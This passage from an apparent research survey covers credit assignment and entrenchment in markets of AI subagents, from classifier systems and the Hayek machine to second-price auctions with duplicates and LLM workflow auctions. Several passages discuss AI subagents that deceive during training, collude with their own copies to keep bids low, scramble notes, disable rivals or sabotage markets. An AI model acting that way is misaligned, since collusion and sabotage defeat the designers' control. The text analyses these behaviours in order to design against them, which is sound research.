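Xu and Hubinger care about this because refraining resembles deception during training, where a system gives up something now so that a later version of it can gain. They suggest looking for a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, under which an agent would always defect against its own copies. Causal decision theory comes close, since an agent following it considers only what its choice causes, and so would press. But such agents do worse in these situations than agents that cooperate, so a capable one would have a reason to change its own decision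 rule.

A market whose subagents are copies of one language model with different prompts seems a likely place for this kind of reasoning. The counterpart of the button might be a lock that keeps newcomers out. The current holder could remove the lock to speed up its own work at its successors' expense. Each holder might leave it in place because it expects that earlier holders did the same, and the record of bids and payments would not show why.

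## The bucket brigade and the Hayek machine

When subagents do pay each other, the payment rules determine which ones grow rich. In the earliest internal markets, some subagents grew rich without doing anything useful. Later designers fixed this by letting only one subagent at a time own the right to act, which raised the question of whether an owner could refuse to give it up.

### Holland's bucket brigade

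John Holland's subagents were simple rules called classifiers, which communicated through a shared list of messages. Each rule has a condition and a message. When a message on the list meets the condition, the rule may bid to post its own message in the next cycle. Some messages make the system act. As Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber explain in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (2001), a rule's bid depends on its strength, which is Holland's name for wealth. Several high bidders can win at once, and they pay the rules whose messages from the previous cycle met their conditions. Those rules have already paid the ones before them, so credit moves back along the line, which gave the bucket brigade its name.

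Suppose the delivery robot has three rules, which pick up the key, open the door and collect the parcel for a reward of 10. Each starts with a strength of 4 and always bids half its strength. Nothing comes before the key rule, so its bid leaves the system. In the first round every rule bids 2. The parcel rule pays 2, receives 10 and ends with 12, while the other two end where they began. In the second round the parcel rule bids 6, and the door rule receives it. The bids then develop as follows:

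| Round | Key rule bids | Door rule bids | Parcel rule bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 9.75 |

The door rule first profits in round 2 and the key rule in round 3. All three bids climb towards 10, where each rule pays out what it takes in. The rules lose their profit even without rivals, because their bids rise with their strength. But tying bids to strength also makes it hard for a new rule to get a turn. A new rule with a strength of 4 would bid 2 against an established rule's 10, even if it could earn 15.

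*The Credit Assignment Problem* describes how parasitic rules exploited the bucket brigade. They gained wealth by activating useful rules without contributing anything. Suppose a fourth rule copies the door rule's message whenever the robot opens the door. In round 6 it would take half of the parcel rule's 9.75. The door rule would pay 8.5 and get back less than 5, so its strength and its later bids would fall. A useless rule that bid 6 could eventually outbid it, and the robot would stop in front of a closed door.

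A rule could also profit just by being active when a reward arrived, because active rules usually shared it. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, compare this to a tragedy of the commons, since a rule could collect its share even if its action made the system worse. They add that classifier systems rarely sustained chains of more than a few rules. Some researchers dropped payments between rules and evolved whole sets of rules, keeping or discarding each set as a whole, but this meant giving up Holland's aim of learning while the system runs.

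These parasites are like the free riders in Demski's argument about traffic forecasts. Free riding discourages a rule from opening doors, just as it discouraged a forecaster from causing traffic jams. A payment scheme that stops free riding will let subagents profit from setting up later rewards, whether or not the designers would approve of how they do it.

### Ownership in the Hayek machine

Eric Baum's Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, stops parasites by letting only one subagent own the whole world at a time. In the version Baum built with Igor Durdanovic, every subagent runs its program on a simulated copy of the world and estimates the value of the state it would reach. It bids that estimate in an auction like the delivery robot's, and then only the winner can act, collect rewards and sell the world.

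A parasite would now have to buy the world before it could profit. If it paid 8 for the world while the robot was holding the key, did nothing and then tried to sell, buyers would see that the door was still closed and would offer no more than 8.

Baum and Durdanovic designed the market so that everything has an owner, trades are voluntary, and whatever one subagent pays, another receives. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 design already required this conservation of credit, but, as Kwee and colleagues note, its subagents could still steal from one another. Baum and Durdanovic argue that under all three conditions, if subagents accept only profitable trades, a newcomer can make money only by increasing what the world pays the system. Payments between subagents cancel out, so any other profit would have to come at another subagent's expense, and that subagent would refuse the trade.

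This argument leaves out the subagent that the newcomer displaces. Suppose an incumbent regularly buys control for 5 and gets back 8. A newcomer that takes the same action and bids 6 makes 2. The seller gains 1, the incumbent loses its profit of 3, and the reward from the world does not increase. The incumbent gets no compensation because it did not own the world when it lost the auction. Rivals take away an incumbent's economic rent in this way. Once the winning bid reaches 8, a newcomer can profit only by being better. Baum had described this condition in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), writing that new agents can enter "if and only if they have greater expected utility than direct competitors".

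Whenever a subagent's wealth exceeds ten times a new subagent's starting balance, it creates a mutated copy of itself and pays the copy's starting balance. In return, it receives a tenth of the copy's profits plus a small fixed sum. If a subagent's wealth falls below its own starting balance, the machine removes it and returns the remaining money to its parent. The machine also charges a tiny tax for each instruction a program runs.

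### What it learned, and what broke it

Baum and Durdanovic tested the machine mainly on Blocks World, a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. The machine had to copy the colours of the first stack onto the second, moving one block at a time and using the other two stacks as workspace. Copying a stack of n blocks earned a reward of n, but only if the copy was complete when a subagent declared the job done.

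In the best run, the machine solved almost 90% of puzzles with 200 blocks to copy and three colours. Hundreds of subagents acted in turn before any reward arrived. Training took about a week on a single processor of the time, and the trained system solved new puzzles in seconds. Most of the population, about a thousand subagents, specialised in adding correct blocks, while a few cleared away wrong ones or declared the job done.

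These runs used a built-in function that counted the blocks already in the right place. Without it, the machine managed about 50 blocks. The other learning methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried managed at most 8 blocks with the function and about 4 without it. Baum (1999) reports in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* that an earlier Hayek machine could handle stacks of any height, but only with simple hand-made features and rewards for partial progress. The 2000 version did much worse on Rubik's cube, where it stopped improving with about half the cube solved.

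One recorded solution of Rush Hour, a puzzle about freeing a blocked car, shows how the prices worked. The first subagent bought control for 6.75 and sold it for 7.37. The second sold it for 9.21 and the third for 13.74. The fourth then won two auctions in a row, paying itself in the second, and collected a reward of 13. It lost 0.74 on this puzzle but made money on others. The third subagent made 4.53, so competition had not removed its rent here.

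Baum and Durdanovic also ran the machine with its rules broken. When the economy had a source of new money, such as money given to newcomers from outside the market, the subagents learned to exploit it and stopped solving puzzles. For example, if a newcomer pays 11 of this money for control worth 5, the seller keeps the extra 6, and the market could start to favour subagents that attract buyers who overpay. When a high tax drained money too quickly, the population collapsed into essentially random programs.

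They broke ownership by choosing the winner at random, with chances proportional to the bids. An owner could then lose the world to a low bidder and receive far less than its value. In these runs the machine never solved puzzles of more than six blocks, even with the counting function, and it made no progress on Rubik's cube.

That result is discouraging because choosing winners at random would be a simple way to give newcomers a chance. But the test gave every weak bidder a chance of winning every auction. If a bad subagent wins one auction in ten, only about three in 100,000 chains of 100 auctions will have no bad winners. A market that let in one newcomer at a time, in a few auctions, might lose much less.

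### A second attempt, with memory

Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a later version, Hayek4, and found it hard to reproduce. They first gave it five ready-made subagents that Baum and Durdanovic had reported could together solve Blocks World puzzles of any size. These reached a stack of 30 blocks within 1,000 puzzles. When the subagents could create unmutated copies of themselves, progress became much slower. Kwee and colleagues thought the newcomers were disrupting the established team, because the bidding scheme always let a new subagent win.

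The system usually stalled at five blocks when it had to find its own subagents. This casts some doubt on how robust Baum and Durdanovic's results are, although Kwee and colleagues had changed several details, such as giving a fixed reward of 100 instead of one that grew with the task.

They then added a memory that could hold a single 0 or 1 and tested it in a small maze where two places looked identical but required moves in opposite directions. After about 1,000 attempts, the subagents had learned to set the memory differently on the two routes and read it at the identical-looking places. The number of subagents grew to more than 1,000 and then shrank to eight.

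All eight subagents ended up bidding 100, exactly the reward, so they no longer made a profit. But their wealth still ranged from about 100 to 950. A subagent can therefore stay rich after it stops making a profit, and under other market rules it could use that wealth to outbid a better newcomer.

The system also kept an unnecessary step for setting the memory. A shorter route would have earned the same 100, so a newcomer that found one had almost nothing to gain. The extra step is therefore probably not a case of entrenchment, though it looks like one.

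### Whether an incumbent can keep newcomers out

These markets differ in how they let a newcomer in:

| Market | Newcomer's first bid | Who pays its starting balance | When it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier systems | Depends on its starting strength | The system | When bankrupt |
| Baum and Durdanovic | Its own estimate, up to its wealth | Its parent | When it falls below its starting balance |
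| Kwee and colleagues | Just above its rivals' bids | Its parent | After a long period without acting |
| *Economy of Minds* | Just above its rivals' bids | The system | When bankrupt |

In the three later markets, the previous owner receives the newcomer's whole bid, and the subagent that would otherwise have won gets nothing. A displaced incumbent therefore has an incentive to resist the newcomer, even when the price benefits the seller.

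In Baum and Durdanovic's machine, wealth alone gives an incumbent little protection against an honest newcomer. A newcomer starts with a balance equal to the largest reward the system has ever earned, so it can usually afford to bid what control is worth. But an owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone and paying itself, which Baum and Durdanovic treat as a property right. This could do only limited harm in their experiments, because the winner of the first auction in each new puzzle paid its bid to the outside world. An owner that kept control during one puzzle by bidding 100 would have to pay out the 100 if it bid the same way at the start of the next. In a market that never restarts, the owner would never have to make that payment.

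The machine's strict removal rule is a bigger obstacle for newcomers. Suppose a newcomer gains 1 on three-fifths of its wins and loses 1 on the rest. It makes money on average, but if it is removed as soon as it falls one unit below its starting balance, it has a two-in-three chance of eventually being removed. If it could lose a starting balance of 5 before being removed, that chance would be 13%, and with a balance of 10 it would be less than 2%. *Economy of Minds* proves more generally that a larger starting balance makes a profitable newcomer more likely to survive.

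Making parents fund newcomers creates a conflict of interest. A parent that earns 3 in each auction and loses its place to a child earning 2 gets back only 0.2, plus the small fixed sum. Baum and Durdanovic chose their rules to resemble what an owner might reasonably choose, but a parent with a choice would do better not to create such a child. The rule keeps the market open to newcomers because parents create children automatically, even when it is against their interest.

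They also tried a version with separate creators, which do not bid and so have no position of their own to protect. Their income is a share of the profits of the agents they create. After a week, this version performed 30% to 50% better than a control that replaced the creators' designs with random mutations. But the creators used so much computing time that the system did no better than the simpler one.

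*Economy of Minds* sets a newcomer's fixed bid slightly above the highest competing bid in the first auction it can enter. This guarantees the newcomer at least one turn and limits the incumbent's rent. If control is worth 10 and newcomers enter at most 0.5 above the current best bid, the paper's proof implies that the winning bid eventually settles between 9.5 and 10. A surviving winner can then expect to keep at most 0.5 per win. The proof assumes that good newcomers keep arriving, so it does not cover an incumbent that can prevent their creation.

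*Economy of Minds* gives newcomers money from outside the market, a practice that had ruined Baum's early market. To limit the damage, when a subagent goes bankrupt during a task, the system removes it, restores the others' balances, and reruns the task, so no one keeps what the bankrupt subagent overpaid on that task.

Some newcomers are variations on the richest subagent and others are corrected versions of failed ones. On a test of financial research, the full system averaged 52.5% accuracy. The average was 26% without the corrected versions and 33.5% without the variations. In this test, at least, basing newcomers only on successful subagents, as the Hayek machine does, would have lowered accuracy.

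The researchers also added a generalist with access to every tool to a market of specialists with one tool each, to see whether it would take over. Its offspring briefly multiplied, but the generalist population soon fell back to one, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight members each. This is evidence that broad ability does not automatically lead to monopoly, but it is weaker evidence about entrenchment, because the generalist had no special means of obstructing its rivals.

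### The deep market and its holding charge

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call their general version of these auctions a deep market, because control of the world passes through a sequence of subagents. Their algorithm can run without breaks between tasks, so a subagent that outbids everyone could keep control indefinitely. To prevent this, they impose a holding charge, which takes a fraction ε of the controlling subagent's wealth at every step. This money leaves the market because no one receives it.

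Suppose ε is 1% and a holder with wealth of 100 always bids everything it has. If it earns nothing, its wealth falls below 10 after about 230 steps, and a newcomer with an allowance of 10 can take over. But if the holder earns 0.5 at every step, its wealth settles at 50, where the charge equals the income. A holder that cared about profit would do better to sell, but a fixed program that always bids everything would stay. No newcomer with an allowance of 10 could remove it, even one that could earn 3 at every step.

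Raising the charge to 10% would reduce the holder's wealth to 5 and let the newcomer in. But it would also take about 65% of a subagent's wealth during a useful job that needed control for ten steps in a row, compared with about 10% at the lower rate. A rich subagent would lose more on such a job than a poor one, because the charge depends on wealth rather than on the holder's selling price, as a self-assessed tax would. The charge therefore discourages long periods of control whether or not anyone is being kept out. Baum and Durdanovic's experience with high taxes suggests that draining too much money could also wreck the market.

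*Economy of Minds* also has a periodic charge, but every subagent pays the same amount, including newcomers still waiting for a turn. The charge removes idle subagents but doesn't specifically make holding control expensive. Making it ten times larger lowered average accuracy on a mathematics test from 43.9% to 41.8%.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also suggest a "wide market", in which subagents buy separate parts of the world. A newcomer could then start with something small, such as the right to work on one part of a message, without having to outbid the owner of everything. But finding prices for many goods at once is much harder than holding an auction, and the proposal does not solve the problems of dividing a world that subagents see only partly.

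Their paper reports no experiments with either market or with the holding charge. Its one theorem shows that a deep market can reproduce the calculations of a standard neural network if the right subagents already have all the money. The theorem doesn't cover how those subagents would get the money, and the paper lists a proof that the market gives the best policy a fair chance as future work.

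## Second-price auctions with duplicate bidders

Chang and colleagues proved in 2020 that a market of self-interested bidders can settle on the best available policy, but not that it always will. Their design, which they call a cloned Vickrey society, changes the Hayek machine so that the winner of each auction pays the second-highest bid and every subagent has a duplicate that can take the same action. The duplicates fix flaws in the second-price auction, including one that lets a weak subagent keep control for free.

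As before, the winner's payoff is its reward plus the discounted highest bid at the next step, minus the price it pays. The losers receive 0.

### Why honest bids are an equilibrium

If every other subagent bids its Q-value, the next winning bid is the best Q-value available in the next state. Control is then worth exactly as much to each subagent as the Q-value of its own action. With γ again at 0.8, that value is 8 for the opener at the closed door, so it should bid 8. No subagent can gain by bidding anything else, so Q-value bidding is a Nash equilibrium.

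The value of control here depends on later bids, unlike in a single second-price auction. If the fetchers bid only 3, opening the door would be worth 2.4, and the opener could lose money by bidding 8. The opener should bid its Q-value only if later bidders bid theirs.

Chang and colleagues could rule out other equilibria only for tasks with a fixed last step. At that step there is nothing left to sell, so control is worth only its immediate reward. Any bid other than that reward is weakly dominated, meaning that it never does better than bidding the reward and sometimes does worse. If all the bidders discard dominated bids, subagents at the previous step know how much they will get for selling control, so they also do best by bidding what control is worth to them. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step.

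The proof works backward from a task's last step, so it doesn't cover endless tasks. In an endless task, subagents might overvalue control by 1 today because they expect the next buyers to overvalue it by 1.25, and those buyers might expect an error of about 1.56 after that. The proof also requires bidders to discard weakly dominated bids. A subagent that learns by trial and error may not, because a dominated bid can earn exactly as much as an honest one until a rival bids between the two.

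### Keeping control for nothing

Chang and colleagues give an example with two subagents. Control is worth 1 to the weaker and 2 to the stronger, but the weaker bids 100 and the stronger bids 0. The weaker wins, pays the stronger's bid of 0, and makes 1. To win, the stronger would have to bid more than 100 and pay 100 for something worth 2, losing 98. The weaker can't do better because it already wins and pays nothing. Neither gains by changing its bid alone, so this too is a Nash equilibrium, and the system earns 1 when it could earn 2.

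The bid of 100 deters the stronger subagent at no cost to the incumbent, which would have to pay the 100 in a first-price auction. Any bid above 2 would work as well, so in a market that caps bids at wealth, a weak subagent can keep out a better rival just by being wealthy enough. A balance of 3 would be enough, but a balance of 1 would not.

The position is fragile, though. The stronger subagent loses nothing by bidding 1.9, which would make the incumbent pay 1.9 for something worth 1. After a few such exploratory bids, the incumbent would learn to lower its own bid. But the stronger subagent has no incentive to make them, because it earns 0 either way.

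Adding more bidders does not remove such equilibria. *All equilibria of the Vickrey auction* (Blume and Heidhues, 2004) describes every equilibrium for three or more bidders with private, random values, and *All Nash Equilibria of the Multi-Unit Vickrey Auction* (Blume, Heidhues and colleagues, 2006) extends the result to several identical items. With one item for sale, one bidder can bid at least the highest possible value while all the others bid 0, however many there are. In a milder version with values from 0 to 10, one bidder might never bid below 6, while the others bid only when their values are above 6. The first bidder then wins with a value of 1 against a rival with a value of 5.

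Blume and colleagues found that any positive reserve price, a minimum that the winner must pay, leaves honest bidding as the only equilibrium. The privileged bidder stays out when its value is below the reserve, so its rivals sometimes have a chance of winning and start to bid. Their bids become prices that the privileged bidder might have to pay, so it can no longer bid more than its value without risking a loss.

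This remedy relies on values that vary unpredictably. If the values are always 1 and 2, a reserve of 0.5 only cuts the weaker subagent's profit to 0.5. Dislodging it would take a reserve above 1, and a designer who knew enough to set one would have little need for the auction. Randomly leaving the incumbent out of a few auctions may be more practical. If at least two other subagents remain, they have to bid against each other, and if they keep those bids when the incumbent returns, overbidding becomes expensive for it.

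### What a duplicate changes

In the earlier example with values of 10, 7 and 4, the strongest subagent kept an economic rent of 3. A duplicate that also bids 10 raises the price to 10 and eliminates that rent. Driving out the subagent that bids 7 no longer lowers the price the winner pays, because the duplicate now sets it, so the winner would gain only by removing the duplicate.

Duplicates also restore credit conservation. When two duplicates bid honestly, the two highest bids are equal, so the buyer pays exactly what the seller receives. Without duplicates, a fetcher that bids 10 and pays 7 leaves a shortfall of 3, because the payoff formula credits the opener with the full bid of 10 before discounting. The fetcher's bid also does not affect the price it pays, so it could bid 50, and the opener would then expect a discounted 40 for opening a door to a parcel worth 10. Chang and colleagues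 call this a market bubble. Subagents earlier in the task will steer the robot towards whichever situation attracts the highest bid, whatever that situation is worth.

A duplicate also removes the main exception to Demski's free-rider argument, the case where only the investor can use the results of its plan. A subagent might scramble its working notes so that no rival can take over halfway through a task, but its duplicate runs the same program and can read them, so it will bid the full value of the half-finished task.

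The argument extends to plans of any length. Suppose the others all bid their Q-values and payments conserve credit. Buying control then costs the full value of the present situation, and selling it brings in the full value of the next one. The profit on a step is

reward now + γ × (value of the next situation) − (value of the present situation)

A subagent's profit from a step is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. Even over a hundred such steps, a far-sighted subagent could not make a profit, whether it sold control each time or kept it. This is the best theoretical case that competition removes the profit from long plans. It requires that the duplicate can do everything the original can, and that rivals keep bidding honestly whatever the original does.

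### Three ways to pay

In Chang and colleagues' experiments, each subagent's neural network produces a range of likely bids, and the subagent draws its actual bid from that range at random. Two duplicates therefore rarely bid exactly the same amount, and it matters which bid changes hands. Chang and colleagues compared three rules:

| Payment rule | Seller receives | Buyer pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
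| Bucket brigade | Highest bid | Highest bid | Bidders gain by bidding below their value |
| Plain second-price | Highest bid | Second-highest bid | The market has to create money |
| Credit-conserving second-price | Second-highest bid | Second-highest bid | Sellers get too little if the runner-up is weak |

The researchers first tested whether subagents bid honestly in a one-step task with four actions, which had fixed rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They left some subagents out of each round at random so that every subagent sometimes won and could learn its value. The second-price market with duplicates produced the bids closest to the true values and chose the best actions most reliably. Bids were more scattered without duplicates, because a subagent with no close rival pays the same price whether or not its bid is accurate.

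Inaccurate bids did little harm there because nothing came after them. In the next test, Chain, the system started at one end of a row of six positions, moved left or right at each step, and earned 0.8 only if it reached the other end within 20 steps.

Without duplicates, no payment rule led to the best policy. Under the bucket brigade and the credit-conserving rule, bids fell almost to zero. A sole serious buyer had no reason to bid much, so each seller passed less back to the one before it. Under the plain second-price rule, bids stayed high, but the subagent that moved left outbid the one that moved right. This bubble appeared even with duplicates. The other two rules worked once every subagent had a duplicate, and the subagents learned fastest under the credit-conserving rule, with bids closest to the Q-values. Duplicates were therefore not enough to prevent bubbles, because the payment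 rule also had to conserve credit.

Credit conservation also matters for entrenchment. Suppose control is worth 10 and a subagent that already holds it bids 100 in the next auction, while its rivals bid 10. Under the plain second-price rule, the formula credits the subagent with 80 after discounting as the seller and charges it 10 as the buyer. A subagent that looked two steps ahead could profit by staying in control. The credit-conserving rule would base both payments on the rivals' bid of 10.

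In another test, Duality, an incumbent subagent kept control permanently even though no subagent obstructed another. The system could earn 0.5 per step by alternating between two positions, A and B, or 0.3 per step by staying at B. One subagent, the leaver, could move from B to A, but its action at A led to endless penalties. The other, the stayer, could remain at B or return there from A.

Without duplicates, the stayer was the only serious bidder at A, so the second-highest bid there was 0. Under the credit-conserving rule, the leaver therefore got nothing for bringing the system to A, so it valued control at B only at its reward of 0.5. The stayer earned 0.3 at B and could then sell control to itself at the leaver's bid of 0.5, so control was worth about 0.8 to it. It won every auction, and the system stayed at B. When a second stayer competed for control at A, the leaver could sell at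 a good price, and the system learned a better policy. The cause of the original failure was the lack of a second buyer at A, though someone who watched only the auctions at B might have blamed the stayer's power there.

### Distant rewards from one-step problems

Each subagent in this design only has to solve a one-step problem, and Chang and colleagues tested whether this was enough for harder tasks.

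In Two Rooms, the subagents had ready-made skills for opening a red door, reaching a green square and reaching a blue one. Training first rewarded reaching the green square, then the blue one. The market learned the first task faster than a single network that chose among the same skills, and it adapted much faster after the switch. Fewer of its connections changed, and they changed by less. In Mental Rotation, subagents had to straighten rotated and shifted images of handwritten digits. Each subagent could make one kind of turn or shift, and the system earned a reward of 1 if a separate classifier then recognised the digit. The mean return was 0.933.

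Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) tried to explain the fast adaptation in *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*. They proved that if a task never returns to the same situation, learning from one step at a time lets the system correct one decision without disturbing the others. Standard policy-gradient methods lack this property because they adjust the probabilities of all the actions together. In a task of three decisions where only the last one had to change, the market adapted 13.9 times as fast as PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method.

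The auction may explain only part of the market's success. When the learners returned to a task they had learned earlier, the market was more than ten times as fast as ordinary PPO, but a version of PPO with a separate network for each action did about as well. The proof also covers existing one-step methods that have no auction, provided each action has its own network.

### Whether a copy is a rival

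In the main experiments, a subagent and its duplicate shared the same parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. In the 2021 paper, Chang and colleagues describe this as each agent bidding twice. This setup breaks the equilibrium in which one subagent bids 100 and the other bids 0. If the weaker subagent bids 100, its duplicate also bids about 100, so the winner pays about 100 for something worth 1, and training pushes the bids down. A duplicate with its own parameters might not help, because it could bid 0 like the other bidders and leave the incumbent's price at 0.

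Sharing parameters creates a different danger, which is that copies may keep their bids low together. Suppose control is worth 10 to both copies and 7 to the nearest outsider. If both copies bid 10, neither makes a profit. If both bid 7.1, the winner makes 2.9. Training did not teach the copies to keep their bids low deliberately, because each learned from its own bids and payoffs as though the other's bid were fixed. Against a copy that bids 7.1, a bid of 7.2 wins, so the bids climb back towards 10. Copies of a language model might instead use the superrational reasoning that Xu and Hubinger describe, and keep their bids low without communicating.

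Chang and colleagues also tried duplicates with separate parameters and found little difference in the system's overall performance. But these subagents were far too simple to reason about their copies. In the numerical tests, each bidding network had a single layer of 16 units and could learn only what to bid, because its action was fixed in advance. No subagent could hide a key, scramble its notes or disable its duplicate, so the experiments could not show whether duplicates would withstand an attack.

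The subagents could not become rich, because the training procedure used payoffs only as a learning signal and kept no running balances, and all bids lay between 0 and 1. They were myopic from the start because the researchers trained them on the payoff from one sale at a time. Competition made that payoff track long-run value, but it did not cause their myopia.

### Rivals that are only similar

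In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) argue that exact duplicates are unrealistic in a market whose participants have a choice. A bidder with a duplicate expects no profit, so it has little reason to risk bidding. Bidders therefore have good reason not to copy themselves and to stop others from copying them.

The designer of an internal market can duplicate subagents without asking them, but zero profit is a problem there too if subagents can go bankrupt. A subagent that is equally likely to gain or lose 1 each turn is certain to run out of money eventually, whatever its starting balance. A holding charge would speed this up. The market could therefore lose its best subagents by chance unless it left them a small profit or topped up their balances.

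Gemp and colleagues tested the opposite extreme in a simulated network of translators, each able to convert text between one pair of languages. Delivering a text in the right language earned $1, and every translation had a cost. With only one translator per pair, many faced no rival bidders when they bought a text. Under the plain second-price rule, the operator had to add as much as $0.88 to a single sale to pay the seller. Under the credit-conserving and first-price rules, sellers received almost nothing, so they could not cover their costs and went bankrupt. This left more buyers without rivals, until the whole market failed. An incumbent that drove out its last competitor could bankrupt its own suppliers in the same way, and a myopic one would not anticipate this.

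The market recovered when each language pair had several translators whose costs were within 50% of a base cost. It found the cheapest route from French to Korean, through Spanish and English, for $0.04. Two of the four bidding methods still performed poorly with two translators per pair, but all of them succeeded with four translators. Near-substitutes were therefore enough, but they changed the ranking of the payment rules. Chang and colleagues had preferred the credit-conserving rule, which works well when the second-highest bid is almost equal to the highest. Gemp and colleagues chose first-price auctions because the credit-conserving rule passed too little back when the runner-up was noticeably worse.

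They then built a market of language models that searched four collections of documents and combined what they found. Two subagents, with different instructions for writing queries, competed to search each collection. The market answered 73.4% of questions correctly. A single controller using the same small model answered 48.4% correctly, and one using a larger model reached 78.8% at about ten times the cost.

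When the bidders learned by PPO, as they had in Chang and colleagues' experiments, the market scored only 40.0%. PPO compared each profit with the subagent's own past average. As competition reduced profits, even the profit from a successful auction could fall below that average, so the subagents bid too low.

Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, calculated how much near-substitutes limit the damage when the best bidder in a first-price auction bids too low and loses. Without any assumption about the competition, an equilibrium still achieves at least 63% of the best possible value, provided nobody bids more than control is worth to it. If two bidders always value control at a fraction α or more of the average best value, the guarantee rises to

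(1 − 1/e) + α/e

where e is about 2.718. For α = 0.5 this is 82%.

The guarantee is much weaker when competition is unreliable. If two bidders reach 90% of the average best value, but only nine times in ten, the guarantee stays at about 63%. It is 74% with four such bidders and 84% with sixteen. These figures are for a single auction, and the losses could add up over a long task.

Both studies leave the question of sabotage open. Gemp and colleagues trained the bidding but kept the language models fixed, assumed that bidders were myopic, and left malicious bidding for later work. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that the operator enter its own model in the auction, and an incumbent would find this rival harder to remove. If control is worth 10 to the incumbent and the operator's model always bids 6, the incumbent can gain at most 4, even after every other competitor has gone.

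## Auctions among hypotheses, and who may interrupt a plan

In most of the markets so far, a newcomer gets one starting balance and is deleted if it runs out of money. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an auction that never deletes bidders and keeps paying each one a small allowance. The paper proves that under these rules even a very rich incumbent cannot shut out a bidder forever. But the auction covers only decisions that pay off immediately. In a market for longer plans, the designer also has to decide whether a rival may take over halfway through, and either choice causes problems.

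### Promises, tests and allowances

The theory is about an agent that faces an endless series of decisions and cannot work out everything relevant to them. For example, one option might pay 1 if a distant binary digit of π is 1 and nothing if it is 0, while another always pays 0.6. Standard decision theory requires the agent to calculate the digit, which may be far more than any computer can do. Oesterheld and colleagues wanted a standard of rationality that such an agent could meet by learning.

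The subagents in this market are hypotheses, programs that recommend an option for each decision and promise a reward between 0 and 1. Each hypothesis bids its promise, or its whole wealth if that is less. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and receives the reward. The winning bid is also the agent's estimate of the reward it is about to receive. The payment leaves the market, so the previous winner gets none of it.

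Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent "boundedly rational" and "inductive" if it meets two criteria:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall on those tests grows without limit.

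Neither is enough alone. Suppose every decision is between a bet on a new digit of π and a certain amount x that changes each time. An agent could avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, however badly it chose. But one hypothesis recommends the certain amount and promises exactly x. This promise is always kept, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only a limited number of times, and its estimates must rise to at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises slightly under 0.5, which the bet earns on average if nobody can predict the digits. The agent must therefore estimate at least about 0.5 or x, whichever is larger. To avoid overestimating, it must also earn that much, so it has to take the bet when x is below 0.5 and the certain amount when x is above 0.5.

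The auction meets both criteria because of how it pays allowances. Each hypothesis must receive unlimited funds over time, while the average amount handed out per round, to all hypotheses together, must go to zero. The paper's example numbers the hypotheses 1, 2, 3 and so on, and pays

allowance to hypothesis i in round n = 1/(n × i²)

A hypothesis that keeps promising more than the winning bid must eventually win again. Its allowances add up without limit, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper bound, so if it never won again, its balance would eventually pass 1. No promise can be higher than 1, so from then on it would have enough to bid whatever it promises, and it would win the next time it promised more than the winning bid.

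Because of the i², the market hands out only about 1.64/n in total in round n. That averages about 0.012 per round over the first 1,000 rounds and 0.00002 over the first million. The agent's total overestimation cannot exceed the sum of these allowances, because hypotheses can overbid only with money they have received or earned. Outside money ruined Baum and Durdanovic's market, but here the inflow shrinks until it hardly matters.

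Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe the paper's main result as a precise version of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that competition leaves no easy profits in market prices. But competition can take an extremely long time to remove those profits. With the example allowances, a hypothesis that never wins reaches a balance of 1 after 31 rounds if it is second on the list, after 4,550 rounds if it is third, and after more than 10⁴³ rounds if it is tenth. An incumbent that bids 0.5 against the tenth hypothesis would be effectively permanent, because it would be safe for about 3 × 10²¹ rounds.

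A designer can speed this up by replacing n with its square root, which still satisfies both conditions on allowances. The tenth hypothesis then reaches 1 after about 2,600 rounds. However, this weakens the limit on overestimation, because allowances over those rounds average about 0.064 per round instead of 0.005, giving bad hypotheses far more money to lose on bad bids.

### What an incumbent can still do

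Even in the long run, a hypothesis with a rare skill can use its profits to control decisions it is bad at. Suppose a delivery robot alternates between navigation and loading. The incumbent hypothesis can earn 0.9 from navigation, where its rivals can earn only 0.4, so it wins with a bid of 0.5 and saves 0.4. In loading, a rival bids 0.5 and would reliably earn it, but the incumbent bids 0.6, earns only 0.2 and loses the 0.4 it saved. The robot expects 0.55 per decision, the average of the winning bids. It also earns 0.55, so it is not overestimating, but it would have earned 0.7 if the rival had controlled loading.

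This can last only if no other hypothesis uses the navigation method. Oesterheld and colleagues usually assume that the hypotheses include every program that runs within some time limit. Some of these are near-copies of the incumbent, including one that makes the same navigation decisions but promises 0.8. This near-copy delivers what it promises, so the agent cannot keep rejecting it, and the incumbent's savings shrink. The near-copies serve the same purpose as the duplicates in Chang and colleagues' auctions, though the agent might take longer than the age of the universe to reach one far down the list.

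The promises also protect newcomers from unfair comparisons. If the agent ranked hypotheses by their average reward, an incumbent could rank higher because it had handled the easy decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of an agent whose reward is whichever number it picks from a list. A hypothesis that always picks the largest number could look worse than a less sensible one if the agent tested it mainly on lists of small numbers. Under the auction, a newcomer facing a hard decision can promise a reward of 0.3 and has to earn only that much.

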